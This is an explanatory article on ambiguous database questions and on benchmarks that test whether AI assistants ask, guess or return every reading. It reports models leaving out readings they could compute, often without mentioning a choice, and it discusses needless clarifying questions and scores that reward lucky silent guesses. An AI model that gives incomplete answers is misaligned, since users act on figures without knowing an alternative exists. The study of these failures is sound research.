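# Ambiguous Database Questions as a Test of Whether AI Assistants Ask or Guess

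## Database questions with more than one meaning, and the ways an assistant can respond

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Language models do this well enough that software companies sell assistants for it, and people who have never written a query use them to get figures from their employer's data. Many of their questions have several reasonable meanings. Each meaning gives a different query and often a different number, so the assistant has to pick one, ask the user which one they meant, or show more than one. Researchers can run the queries and compare the results to check how the assistant handled the ambiguity.

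### Tables, schemas and queries

Most business databases store data in tables. PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a page in the manual of a widely used database system, defines a table as a named collection of rows that all have the same named columns. A film-rental shop might have a table called `film`, with one row for each film and columns for the title, age rating and price. A second table might hold the copies in stock, with each row pointing to a film. The schema describes these tables, their columns and how they connect, but does not contain the data itself.

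An SQL query describes a result, and the database software works out how to find it. For example, `SELECT title FROM film WHERE rental_duration = 6` returns the title of every film with a six-day rental period. A text-to-SQL model writes the query from the user's question and the schema. The database then runs the query and returns a number or a list.

### One question, two averages

The running example comes from *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026). A user of a film-rental database wants the average rental price per day for each age rating, but no column holds a daily price. According to MySQL's *The film Table*, `rental_rate` is the cost of the whole rental period and `rental_duration` is its length in days. Answering the question requires calculating a daily price from these columns, and the wording allows two ways to do it.

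Suppose the shop has two films, one at $6 for two days and one at $6 for six days. The first costs $3 a day and the second $1 a day, so the average of the daily prices is $2.00. But the average price is $6 and the average duration is four days, and $6 divided by four is $1.50. In SQL, where `AVG` averages over the rows, the two calculations differ by a few characters:

```sql
-- average each film's daily price: 2.00
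SELECT AVG(rental_rate / rental_duration) FROM film;

-- divide the average price by the average duration: 1.50
SELECT AVG(rental_rate) / AVG(rental_duration) FROM film;
```

(To get a separate figure for each age rating, both queries also need an instruction to group the rows by rating.)

Both figures are valid. The $2.00 counts every film once, which suits a customer wondering what a typical film costs per night. The $1.50 is the total price divided by the total days, $12 over eight, so films with long rental periods weigh more, which suits an owner who wants to know roughly what a day of rental earns. The second figure minus the first equals the covariance of daily price and duration divided by the average duration, which here is −2 divided by 4, or −$0.50. If every film had the same rental period, the covariance would be zero and the two queries would return the same figure.

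On the full film database, the two calculations give different results for every age rating, and the differences are too large to come from rounding. Xu and colleagues report the results for three ratings. Averaging the daily prices gives $0.668 for G, $0.642 for PG and $0.662 for R, while dividing the averages gives $0.597, $0.600 and $0.616. Films rated G are the most expensive of the three by the first calculation and the cheapest by the second.

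A reading here is a reasonable meaning of a question that is precise enough to determine a single correct query result. An ambiguous question has at least two readings whose queries can return different results. A question is clear if its wording and context leave only one reading. These definitions closely follow the formal one that Saparina and Lapata (2024) adapted in *AMBROSIA* for a benchmark of ambiguous database questions. They treat the database, including its schema and values, as known, and call a question ambiguous when it maps to two or more queries whose results differ in more than layout. *ABISS* (2026) uses nearly the same definition but adds a store of background knowledge that accompanies the database. A company glossary with the entry "daily price: total price over total days" would therefore make the film question clear without changing its wording.

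### Four responses

An assistant can respond to the film question in four ways, and how well each one serves the user depends on which reading the user intended.

| Response | What the user sees | Cost if the user meant the average of daily prices | Cost if the user meant average price over average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | "$2.00" | None | A wrong figure and no sign of it |
| Guess with its assumption stated | "$2.00, averaging each film's daily price. You could also divide average price by average duration." | A sentence to read | A second request |
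| Clarifying question | "Should every film count equally, or should longer rentals count for more?" | A reply before any figure | A reply before any figure |
| Answer for each reading | "$2.00 if every film counts equally, $1.50 if longer rentals count for more." | A figure to discard | A figure to discard |

When the assistant guesses silently and happens to choose the meaning the user intended, the user gets an answer with the least effort. If the guess is wrong, the harm has no obvious limit, because it depends on what the user does with the number.

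A stated assumption helps only if the reader notices it. "Average of each film's daily price: $2.00" is accurate, but someone who has never thought about the other formula will not notice that the assistant chose between two. Saying that the question left a choice open is more useful than restating the question in slightly more exact words, but people scoring an assistant can easily confuse the two.

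A clarifying question takes time from every user, including those whose meaning the assistant would have guessed correctly. The user also may not be able to answer it. A shop manager who wanted a rough figure, for example, may have no view on how to weight an average. If the request was already clear, the question is a false alarm, and the user has to repeat something they already said. Offering alternatives in that case is also a false alarm.

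Giving an answer for every interpretation avoids the extra exchange, but the number of answers grows quickly. Two independent choices with two options each produce four answers, and three produce eight. This is practical for database questions because a query takes little compute and a number takes little space, but it doesn't work for tasks like booking flights, where the assistant can't book both options.

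Xu and colleagues put the film question to four models in a controlled experiment that separates failing to compute a reading from failing to mention it. Their prompt told the models to state any consequential assumption and to supply SQL for other supported meanings. All four computed the average of daily prices. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Sol did so without mentioning a choice. GPT-6 Luna mentioned the choice but returned only one query, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned it and returned both. This question is only an illustration, but it shows three of the four responses from models given the same instructions.

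Commercial assistants use the fourth, the clarifying question, in different ways. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API* documents two kinds of reply from the company's data assistant. One contains a query, with a sample message that begins "We interpreted your question as". The other, for requests that the software finds ambiguous, contains a list of alternative questions. In the documentation's example, the alternatives are which company had the most revenue and which company placed the most orders. A single reply cannot contain both a query and alternatives. Databricks leaves more to the customer. According to its guide *Curate an effective Genie Agent*, the person who sets up the assistant writes instructions for when it should ask. Databricks warns against vague instructions, such as telling the assistant to ask clarification questions about sales, and recommends specifying when to ask,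 which details are missing and how to word the question. For instance, if a user wants a breakdown of sales performance but doesn't give a time range or a sales channel, the assistant must ask for the missing details first.

That works for gaps that the person writing the instructions has foreseen. A missing time range is easy to foresee, but the difference between two ways of averaging a price is much harder, and instructions are unlikely to cover every such case. Xu and colleagues report that none of the production assistants they looked at returns more than one reading by default, although in their simulated conversations showing the alternatives took fewer user turns than asking.

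### Why databases suit the study

Researchers could study guessing with any kind of request, but database questions make the results easier to score. "Write a short speech for my sister's wedding" leaves far more open than the film question does, and nobody can list all the reasonable speeches. Two people may also disagree on whether a given speech reflects a guess at all.

A query based on the wrong reading of a question still runs and returns a plausible number, whereas a misspelled column name produces an error message, so the user knows to try again. Xu and colleagues regard the wrong reading as the dangerous case for analysts who do not read SQL, and they compare it with a well-known dispute in economics. An influential study by Reinhart and Rogoff reported that high public debt slows growth. It averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a single year of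 data from New Zealand counted as much as decades from elsewhere. With corrected data and every year weighted equally, growth in the high-debt countries was 2.2% a year instead of −0.1%. The data corrections account for part of that difference. Choosing how to average is the same kind of choice as in the film example, and readers could not have seen it from the published figure.

The schema also limits what a question can mean. In the film database, a price per day has to come from `rental_rate` and `rental_duration`, because no other columns in the table would work. In a banking example from Saparina and Lapata, the tables show that a question about an institution could refer to the bank, the branch or both. The stored data narrow the options further. Their question "What activities does each gym offer?" could mean a separate list for each gym or one list of the activities that all the gyms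 share. It is ambiguous in their database because several gyms offer yoga. If no two gyms had a class in common, the second reading would return an empty list, and few people would mean it.

A database schema limits the possible readings of some words less than others. *ABISS* gives the example "List recent courses", where "recent" might mean the last semester, the last academic year or some other period. No schema narrows these to a short, complete list, so a test that checks whether an assistant found every reading has to leave such questions out or choose which readings to count.

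Researchers usually score text-to-SQL by execution match, which means they run the model's query and a reference query and count the model's as correct if the two results agree. This ignores differences in how the queries are written that don't affect the result. For example, `SUM(rental_rate) / SUM(rental_duration)` looks different from both queries above, but it returns $1.50 because dividing total price by total days is another way to write the second reading. Comparing the text of the queries would have wrongly counted it as a third reading. Saparina and Lapata chose SQL partly for this reason and partly because language models already write it well, so a poor score is more likely to reflect trouble with the ambiguity than with the syntax.

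### What running a query cannot show

If the two film queries return $2.00 and $1.50, the choice between them matters, but the results don't show which one the user wanted. Only the user knows that, or a researcher who specified the intended reading in the test beforehand.

Running a query also doesn't show whether it reflects a reasonable reading of the question. A query that divides each film's replacement cost by its rental duration will run and return a figure in dollars per day, but no sensible analyst would call that a rental price. People, or models acting as reviewers, have to judge which queries the wording supports before the results of running them are much use.

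Two readings of a database question can return the same result and still differ in meaning, so matching results don't prove that the question is unambiguous. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) describes a user who wants total revenue from a table with three completed orders, worth $60, $10 and $30, and one pending order with no amount recorded. SQL's `SUM` skips missing values, so the total for all orders and the total for completed orders are both $100. Once someone enters $50 for the pending order, the total for all orders becomes $150, while the total for completed orders stays at $100.

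Two queries that return the same result can easily disagree after a small change to the data. Liang and colleagues took pairs of reference queries from AmbiQT, an earlier collection of ambiguous database questions, swapped two values in a single column and ran both queries again. In 424 of 1,206 eligible pairs, the queries agreed before the swap and disagreed after it. The swaps were artificial, so the figure does not measure how often an ordinary correction would separate two readings in a working database. It still gives an assistant's designer reason to be cautious about dropping an alternative reading because today's results match.

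### Training methods and the wider questions

Three kinds of training can change how a model handles these questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses much the same division for the training that follows a model's initial training on text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training moves it towards responses that people or other models ranked higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict those rankings and then train the language model to score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains on the ranked responses directly, without reinforcement learning. The third kind uses reinforcement learning with a reward that a program can check, and *Tulu 3* (2024) gave it its usual name, "reinforcement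 learning with verifiable rewards". The model receives a fixed reward if its answer is correct and nothing otherwise. For database questions, the check can be execution match. But if each question has only one reference query, a lucky silent guess gets the full reward, while a clarifying question gets none because it returns no result to compare.

Preference training raises a similar, though less mechanical, worry. A rater comparing a finished answer with a clarifying question may well prefer the answer, especially if the guess matches what the rater had in mind, so training on such preferences might make models ask less. Researchers can test this with databases by counting silent guesses before and after training, without relying on anyone's impression of the responses. The other broad question is whether skill learned on databases carries over to different tasks. A model that has learned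 to notice two ways of averaging a rental price might also notice when a request for code or a week's travel plan has two meanings, or it might have learned only about averages.

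## Building test questions whose possible meanings are known

To count silent guesses, a researcher must know what a question could mean before any model answers it. Standard text-to-SQL benchmarks contain many ambiguous questions but record only one reading of each. Several groups have therefore built new test sets, mostly by altering the old ones, and each method has its own faults.

### One reference query for two readings

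The two best-known benchmarks are Spider, from 2018, and BIRD, from 2023. Spider tests whether a model can write queries for many different schemas. BIRD has larger databases and often adds a note of outside knowledge to the question. Both pair each question with a single reference query, so when the wording allows two readings, a model gets credit only for guessing the one that matches the reference query.

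Xu and colleagues found that when neither the question nor BIRD's note contains a word that would settle the reading, such as "all" or "distinct", the reading the references follow depends on who wrote the query. Suppose a question asks for the item with the highest score and several items tie. The references written for BIRD and those written specifically for Spider return one row for over 90% of such questions. But Spider also includes questions from older datasets, and for two of these, Geo and Restaurants, the references return one row in only 21 of 247 cases. A model that always returns one row would look accurate on most of Spider and inaccurate on those two parts. Each group of query writers shows the same habit in its training questions, so a model can learn the habit from examples and be marked correct without detecting that the question has more than one reading.

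Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters on 664 questions from BIRD's development set that leave such a choice open. They edited each reference query to follow the other reading and ran both versions. The answer changed for 156 of the questions, or 23%, about a tenth of the whole development set. One of these questions is how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a partner bank called AB. The query has to match accounts to transactions, which produces one row per transaction. The reference query counts those rows and returns 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55.

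They also put 137 questions with this problem to four models. Two authors checked whether the edited query was a valid reading of each question, and 79 questions passed. Of the models' 316 answers to those questions, 80 (25%) matched BIRD's reference. Another 99 matched the other reading, and accepting those raises accuracy to 57%. On 17 questions, all four models gave the answer that BIRD's scoring counts as wrong. For "Who is the tallest superhero?", the reference returns one hero, although two tie for tallest.

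The 57% covers only questions on which the choice changes the answer, so it doesn't estimate accuracy on BIRD as a whole. A critic could also fairly call the reference of 2,260 a mistake, since it is hard to see as a number of accounts on any reading. Xu and colleagues put suspected mistakes in a separate group, but in counting questions a mistake is hard to tell from a second reasonable reading. They collected 34 cases in which the wording had led a model to count something different from the reference. The two language models that reviewed these cases judged that the wording left the choice open in 7 and settled it in 27. Part of the rise from 25% to 57% may therefore come from repairing bad references rather than from crediting a second reasonable reading. Either way, BIRD is a poor test of asking because it doesn't mark which questions deserve a clarifying question.

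### Editing the schema

Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, kept Spider's questions but changed the databases. Their benchmark, AmbiQT, has 3,046 items with two reference queries each. To make a column name ambiguous, they asked ChatGPT for two synonyms, replaced the original column with two columns with those names, and rewrote the reference query once for each. They removed the original name because Spider's questions often repeat column names word for word, which would have made that column the obvious match. One question asks for the names of high school students and how many friends each has. After the edit, "names" could refer to either `full_name` or `given_name`.

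Changing columns produced 1,240 items, and changing table names in the same way produced 1,417. Another 288 have a column duplicated in a separate table, so a query can read it from either place. The last 101 have an extra table of ready-made totals and averages. A query for the average weight of each type of pet can calculate the figure from the rows in `pets` or look it up in the extra table.

In *PRACTIQ*, Dong, Ashok Kumar and colleagues (2024) also changed Spider's databases and added a conversation to each item. To make "What is the maximum capacity of all stadiums?" ambiguous, for example, they replaced the original `Capacity` column with one for standing capacity and one for seating capacity. A program first edited the reference query to use one of the new columns, and a language model then wrote the user reply that would lead to that query. Because the model never had to write the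 SQL, the final query was less likely to contain an error.

PRACTIQ contains 701 ambiguous questions and 1,101 that the database cannot answer, such as a request for an athlete's nickname when no column holds nicknames. The unanswerable questions guard against rewarding a model that has merely learned to ask whenever a question looks difficult. If the data do not exist, the model should tell the user so rather than waste their time by asking which of two meanings they intended.

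### Generating a database to fit the ambiguity

Saparina and Lapata objected that edited schemas are often unrealistic. A competent designer would not give a film company's database both a table of screenwriters and a table of scriptwriters with the same contents. For AMBROSIA, they generated new databases in which ordinary English would be ambiguous. For example, in a request for screenwriters and editors on work-for-hire contracts, the contract condition could apply to both groups or only to the editors.

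1. They chose one of 16 subject areas and had a small language model, OpenChat, propose concepts with the right structure, here two groups of people who share a property. They kept 881 of 1,883 proposals.
2. The same model wrote the SQL that creates the tables and fills them with a few rows each. The authors threw out databases that failed to build or looked unnatural, which left 846.
3. A program wrote a query for each reading from a template and ran both. It kept the pair only if both queries returned something and the results differed.
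4. People who knew SQL looked at the database and a stiff, machine-made version of the question. They rewrote it as a natural ambiguous question and also wrote one clear question for each reading.

This produced 362 questions in which a phrase can attach to different parts of the sentence. In another 501, the ambiguity comes from the scope of a word such as "each", as in the question about gyms and their activities. The remaining 414 are vague, meaning that a general word could refer to more than one thing in the database, such as a bank or its branch. Templates would have made the vague questions too uniform, so experts wrote those queries by hand. They worked on a simplified database in which the bank and the branch were a single "banking institution", and the authors then restored the two tables to get the separate readings.

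The result is 1,277 ambiguous questions and 2,965 clear ones. Saparina and Lapata acknowledge that the databases are much tidier than a company's, with few rows and plain names. They also warn that some clear questions sound unnatural because they mention tables and columns explicitly.

### Taking words out of a clear question

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) kept Spider's databases and queries but changed the questions. They gave Gemini Ultra 1.0 a clear question, its reference query and a few worked examples. The model rewrote the question to leave out either what the user wanted to know, which group they were asking about, or how to present the result. For example, "Return the number of airports" became "How many are there?" The model also wrote a clarifying question to recover the missing detail. The dataset, AmbigSQL, has 7,000 pairs of clear and ambiguous questions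 for training and 1,034 each for development and testing.

The missing words matter. Gemini Ultra's query matched the reference 31.2% of the time when it was given only the ambiguous question, and 77.0% of the time when it was also given the clarifying question and the user's reply.

However, AmbigSQL keeps only the original query as a reference. "How many are there?" could be about any table in the flight database, and "Tell me about the singers" could call for nearly any query on the singers. Researchers can use the dataset to test whether a model asks for clarification and whether it then reaches the right query. Because the dataset doesn't list the possible readings of each question, they can't use it to measure full coverage, which is the share of ambiguous questions for which a model returns a correct query for every listed reading.

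| Test set | What its builders changed | Ambiguous questions | Reference queries for each | Clear questions for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiQT | Spider's schemas | 3,046 | 2 | None |
| PRACTIQ | Mostly Spider's databases | 701 | Usually 1, for the reading the user confirms | 1,034 from Spider |
| AMBROSIA | Built new databases and questions | 1,277 | 2 or 3 | 2,965, one for each reading |
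| AmbigSQL | The wording of Spider's questions | 9,068 | 1 | 9,068, the original questions |

Real requests can leave several things open at once. *ARCS* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks, including AmbiQT and AMBROSIA, for having at most one ambiguous point in each question. In *CLARITY*, Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues (2026) turn working queries into questions with several ambiguities. They also vary how the user behaves, since a real user may give only part of the missing information. On questions built from Spider and BIRD, they found that leading systems often detect an ambiguity but struggle to identify the part of the schema that causes it. A test with only one ambiguous point makes that weakness harder to see, because a vague "could you clarify?" may be enough to get the missing detail from the user. Questions with several ambiguities take more work to build, because the builder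 has to check how the choices combine.

### Different results on the stored data

The easiest way to check an item is to run all its reference queries and compare the results. Some kinds of AmbiQT item can fail this check. For example, looking up the average weight of a cat in a table of ready-made averages gives the same number as calculating it, if the table is correct. Such an item can show whether a model finds both ways to get the number, but a silent guess does the user no harm until the stored average stops matching the underlying data. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, hundreds of AmbiQT pairs likewise agreed until two stored values were swapped. A test of guessing should use data on which the readings already give different results.

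Very small tables cause the opposite problem, because a query with a faulty condition can easily return the right rows by luck and pass the execution match. AMBROSIA's tables have only three to five rows on average. More varied data would catch more of these false matches. The comparison also needs to tolerate differences in rounding and in the order of tied rows, or equivalent queries will look like different readings. Xu and colleagues allowed for both.

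### Readings that a competent analyst could mean

Language models are unreliable judges of whether both readings of an ambiguous request are reasonable. Xu and colleagues built their own test from groups of requests, each containing an ambiguous request and a clear version of each reading. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed every group, and 307 passed. Two of the authors then judged whether a reasonable analyst could mean either reading, without seeing the tested models' answers. They rejected about a quarter of the 307 groups, leaving 232.

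In most of the rejected groups, the wording or a convention already favoured one reading. All 17 groups about date ranges failed because they relied on "between" two dates being unclear about whether the dates themselves are included. SQL's `BETWEEN` includes them, and so do 254 of the 255 references in BIRD and Spider whose questions use the word without further guidance. Another 15 groups used verbs such as "pass" or "clear" with a cutoff, which already mean going above it. Keeping these groups would have meant marking a model as silently guessing when it followed normal usage, and giving it credit when it asked the user an unnecessary question.

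The authors added a check that depends less on their own judgment. They kept a type of choice only if at least 1% of the relevant BIRD and Spider references follow the less common reading, which left 204 groups. The 1% threshold is low, but meeting it shows that someone writing real queries has taken that reading. Because a stray reference can also be an error, they first reviewed all 1,259 references that seemed to follow the less common reading and discarded 540, most often because the wording had settled the choice. The test's main weakness is that the two people who judged it had also built it. Independent analysts would be better judges, especially if they worked with similar databases.

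Dong and colleagues did use separate judges, but only on a sample. SQL experts checked whether 20 items from each category in PRACTIQ belonged there, and accepted between 80% and 100%, depending on the category. The lowest figure was for questions such as "Who is the Chemistry teacher?", where the table lists both organic and physical chemistry. Some of the experts had apparently not seen the relevant stored values and thought the subject was missing. People judging whether a question is ambiguous therefore need the same data as the model.

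Reviewers also need the background knowledge supplied with the database. *ABISS* includes a request to list the top five students' performance that is ambiguous only because this knowledge is inconsistent. A reviewer who saw only the question and the schema would mark it as clear.

Two readings of a question can both be reasonable even when one is much more likely. Of the correct queries that Llama 3 70B, an open model, wrote for AMBROSIA's attachment questions, more than 97% applied the condition to both groups, for example by requiring both screenwriters and editors to be on work-for-hire contracts. If people intend that reading as often, an assistant that guesses it without asking will nearly always be right, and a clarifying question will usually be a nuisance. AMBROSIA can't show whether they do, because its references list the possible readings but not how often people mean each one.

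### A clear question to match

A model that always asked for clarification would score very well on a test made only of ambiguous questions, so a test also needs clear questions to show whether a model asks unnecessarily. The part of AMBROSIA that *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) uses for testing has 131 ambiguous questions and 309 clear ones, so a model that always asked would make the right decision on 30% of them. AmbiQT has no clear questions, so a model could offer alternatives to every user without lowering its score.

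The clear version should differ from the ambiguous one only in the choice under test. Otherwise, a model might fail the clear question because the rewrite dropped a filter, and the researcher would blame the ambiguity. Language models tend to introduce such changes when they rewrite a question. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of generating the versions for 60 tasks. When the model wrote them directly, 32 drafts kept the shared requirements. When it worked from a plan listing what had to stay the same, 52 did.

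Even when the versions match in content, the ambiguous one may be easy to recognise by its style. AmbigSQL probably has this problem. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 250 example conversations. It then chose correctly between asking and answering on 99.8% of the test questions, but reached a correct final query for only 51.0% of them. A model this weak at SQL is unlikely to have become nearly perfect at comparing questions with schemas. A simpler explanation is that it learned to detect the missing noun in questions like "How many are there?" Training a classifier on the questions without their schemas would test this. If the classifier also scored close to 100%, Zephyr's score would be little evidence that it could notice the two possible averages in "average rental price per day", which looks complete.

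Editing the database avoids that giveaway. The stadium question has the same words in both versions, so the model has to look at the columns to see whether it is ambiguous. But two columns with nearly synonymous names are unusual in a well-designed schema, so a model could learn to ask whenever it sees such a pair, even when the question is clear. A matched item to test for this would keep both columns and ask explicitly for the seating capacity.

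### Readings missing from the list

The stadium question also shows how easily a test builder can overlook a possible meaning. Dong and colleagues treat capacity as either standing or seating capacity. But if a stadium has 20,000 seats and separate standing room for 10,000, many people would say it holds 30,000. A query that adds the two columns to get this third answer would match neither of the single-column references.

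Real databases have the same problem. Xu and colleagues found that a BIRD question about schools in Riverside returns 6 schools if "Riverside" means the school district, 7 if it means the city and 60 if it means the county. A test that listed only the district and the city would mark the county answer wrong, even though an analyst could easily have wanted it.

The effect of leaving a valid reading off the reference list depends on the score. Xu and colleagues tested two readings for each ambiguous request and ignored any others that a model returned. A missing reading can therefore only make their full-coverage figures too high, because a model that misses a valid third reading can still get full credit. Saparina and Lapata also report precision, the share of a model's queries that match one of the references. Precision counts a valid but unlisted reading as an error, so a more thorough model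 can score lower.

Test builders can look for interpretations they missed by collecting model answers that match no reference answer and asking analysts to judge them. Xu and colleagues found the choices for their test in a similar way, by studying BIRD and Spider questions that models got wrong but could answer correctly when given an exact description of the query.

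## Finding out whether a model cannot compute the other meaning or does not mention it

A user who asks for the average rental price per day and gets back only $2.00 cannot tell why the other figure is missing. The model may have been unable to write the second query, or it may have been able to and left it out. Better SQL would fix only the first problem, yet a score that checks just whether both figures came back is the same in both cases. Xu and colleagues built a test called SpecBridge to separate the two. It needs several scores because each one alone rewards some bad way of responding.

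### Five scores and how to game them

Suppose a question has *n* listed readings and a model returns *k* queries. A program runs the queries and pairs them with readings whose reference results they reproduce, using each query and reading at most once. If this gives *m* pairs, recall is *m*/*n* and precision is *m*/*k*. A model that writes the same calculation in two ways gets credit for it only once, and its precision falls. The formulas in Saparina and Lapata (2025), *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, reduce to these ratios when a result either matches or doesn't.

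| Score | Formula | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | *m* / *n*, averaged over questions | Ambiguous |
| Full coverage | questions with *m* = *n* / all questions | Ambiguous |
| Naming rate | responses that say there is a choice / all responses | Ambiguous |
| Precision | *m* / *k*, averaged over questions | Mostly clear |
| False-alarm rate | responses that ask about a settled choice or offer alternatives to it / all responses | Clear |

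A small example uses the shop with two films and a test of two questions. The ambiguous question asks for the average rental price per day, which is $2.00 or $1.50 depending on the reading. The clear question asks for the average of the two films' daily prices, which is $2.00.

| Way of responding | Recall | Full coverage | Naming rate | Precision (clear question) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
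| Always return $2.00 and say nothing else | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always return $2.00 and warn that the question has other meanings | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always return $2.00 and $1.50 and explain both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Return both for the ambiguous question and only $2.00 for the clear one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The silent guesser has perfect precision and no false alarms. Its precision would be perfect on the ambiguous question too, since its only query matches a reading. In practice, too, a model's precision can be much higher than its coverage. When Saparina and Lapata tested GPT-4o on AMBROSIA in 2024, its precision on ambiguous questions was 51.1%, but its full coverage was 0.4%. A model that attaches the same warning to every answer gets a perfect naming rate without helping anyone find the other figure. A model that always lists alternatives gets perfect recall and full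 coverage. Only the model in the last row does well on every score, which requires treating the two questions differently rather than following a fixed habit.

Listing too many readings is a problem in practice. Saparina and Lapata trained a model, IntentRL, to return several readings in one response. *Probing Ambiguity* compared its output with the references for 440 AMBROSIA questions, most of them unambiguous. IntentRL returned every reference result for 362 questions, but for 273 of those it also returned results that no reference contained. IntentRL got only 89 questions (20%) right under a stricter score that allows no extra results.

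The same trade-off appears within a single system. *Probing Ambiguity* proposes a method in which one model call suggests a reading, another looks for a different one, and a confidence threshold determines whether to accept the alternative. When the method accepted every alternative, recall was 0.827 and precision was 0.705. When it rejected every alternative, recall fell to 0.722 and precision rose to 0.862. A developer could therefore improve either score by moving the threshold, without making the model better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones.

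### Three requests that differ in one choice

One of SpecBridge's databases belongs to a student club. An ambiguous request asks how many attendees there were for each event status. A member who went to five events could count as five attendees or as one. For one status, counting every attendance gives 297, while counting each member once gives 30. Two clear requests ask for the same breakdown from the same tables, but one specifies attendance entries and the other specifies different members.

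The model answers each request separately, under the same prompt. Suppose its reply to the ambiguous request gives only the 297 and leaves out the 30. If the model also gets the clear request for different members wrong, the omission is a failure to compute. If it gets that request right, it could write the query, so Xu and colleagues count the omission as a failure to report. The model's explanation then shows whether it at least mentioned the choice or guessed silently. A false alarm can occur only on the clear requests, when the model offers the count that the user ruled out or says that the wording is ambiguous.

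This diagnosis depends on the three requests differing only in the choice, and comparisons in other fields often vary more than that. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ambiguous questions about company accounts, such as whether "operating income" means the whole company or one division. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, answered 91.9% correctly when given the intended meaning and the supporting passage from the accounts, 28.9% when it had to search and ask for itself, and about 0% when given the meaning without the passage. The gap between the first two scores therefore reflects the difficulty of finding the figure as well as of settling the meaning. SpecBridge avoids this problem by giving the model the same schema and documentation for all three requests.

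### Results on 204 groups

Xu and colleagues ran the test on the 204 groups that had passed their hand checks and comparison with real references. The groups cover 12 databases, four each from Spider, BIRD and the newer LiveSQLBench. In 61 groups, the choice is the level at which to average, as in the film question. Another 47 concern what to count, 42 whether a cutoff includes its own value, 29 how to treat missing values and 24 what to do about ties. The remaining group concerns a negation.

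The four models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Each answered in one call, with a main query and up to two alternatives. A program scored the queries by running them, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether the explanation named the choice. Opus was not told which model had written the explanation.

Writing the SQL was seldom the obstacle. The models' answers to the clear requests were right in 80–98% of groups. But among the groups in which a model got both clear requests right, it often returned only one reading for the ambiguous request:

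| Model | Returned both readings, where it could compute both |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

A second measure covers only the groups where a model missed a reading. In 72–94% of those groups, depending on the model, it computed the missing reading correctly when asked for it alone, so better SQL would not have fixed the omission. The percentages in the table show how often a model returned every reading it could compute.

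The explanations made up for only some of the missing queries. The models named the choice in 38–70% of all groups. In 10–65% of the cases where a model named the choice and could compute both readings, it still returned only one reading, with GPT-6 Luna most often. Such a reply at least tells the user that there is a choice to ask about. For Haiku and Luna, however, the most common outcome was to return one reading without mentioning the choice, even though the model could compute both.

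The models raised almost no false alarms. On clear requests, no alternative query returned the reading that the wording had excluded, and at most one of each model's 204 responses claimed that the settled choice was open. Sonnet did this once, after a request that explicitly said to drop districts tied with the tenth. Sonnet therefore did not reach 58% by offering the second reading everywhere, which rules out one explanation of the differences between models. SpecBridge counts false alarms only on the choice it tests. Each model also offered an alternative on some other choice in 4–20 of the 204 clear requests, and some of those alternatives may have been useful and others a nuisance.

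Four groups show how much the outcome depends on the kind of choice. "Both" means the model returned both readings. "Named" means it mentioned the choice but returned only one reading. "Silent" means it returned one reading without mentioning the choice, although it could compute each on request.

| Request, shortened | The two readings | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
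| Average total of the higher-value invoices, with 3.98 as the cutoff | Include or exclude invoices of exactly 3.98 | Both | Both | Both | Silent |
| Attendees for each event status | Count attendance entries or different members | Silent | Both | Silent | Silent |
| Top 10 bank districts by share of accounts | Return 10 rows, or 12 including ties | Silent | Named | Silent | Silent |
| Average antibody results by patient's sex | Count every examination once or every patient once | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

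The models almost never returned both readings for questions about ties. Sonnet, the best of the four, returned both in only one of the 22 tie groups where it could compute both, and no other model did so in more than one. Sonnet did better on levels of averaging (68%) and on what to count (43%). On cutoffs, the models returned both readings in 115 of the 159 cases where they could compute both (72%).

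The wording probably explains much of this. Most of the cutoff requests give a number "as the cutoff" without a word such as "above" or "at least", so a reader notices immediately that something is missing. "Top 10 districts" looks complete until the reader considers that the tenth and eleventh rows might be equal, or what SQL's `LIMIT 10` does when they are. Cutoffs make up a fifth of the groups and the models handle them comparatively well, so the overall percentages would be lower without them.

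When a model guessed silently, it tended to favor one kind of reading. In 61 groups about ties and counting, one reading follows the usual practice of BIRD and Spider's query writers. When a model's main answer matched either reading, it matched the usual one in 76–91% of cases. The models may have learned this habit from similar examples, but the usual reading also takes simpler SQL, and the data fit both explanations. Users can't rely on the pattern, because on BIRD's own questions about ties and counting, 90 answers matched the other reading and only 37 matched the reference.

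### How far the figures depend on the set-up

The request for an explanation does not seem to have distracted the models much. When Xu and colleagues repeated the clear requests with a prompt that asked only for SQL, the number of correct answers changed by at most nine of 204 for any model. When the models could run trial queries on the database before answering, Sonnet answered 396 of 408 clear requests correctly and GPT-6 Sol answered 395. The one-call figures therefore, if anything, understate the models' ability to compute the answers.

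Claude models wrote and reviewed the requests, which might have favoured the Claude models under test. But when GPT-6 Sol rewrote the ambiguous requests in 60 randomly chosen groups, no model returned both readings significantly more or less often. The gap also remains when the groups the authors rejected are included. Across all 307 groups that passed the automatic checks, the models returned both readings in 11–48% of the cases they could compute.

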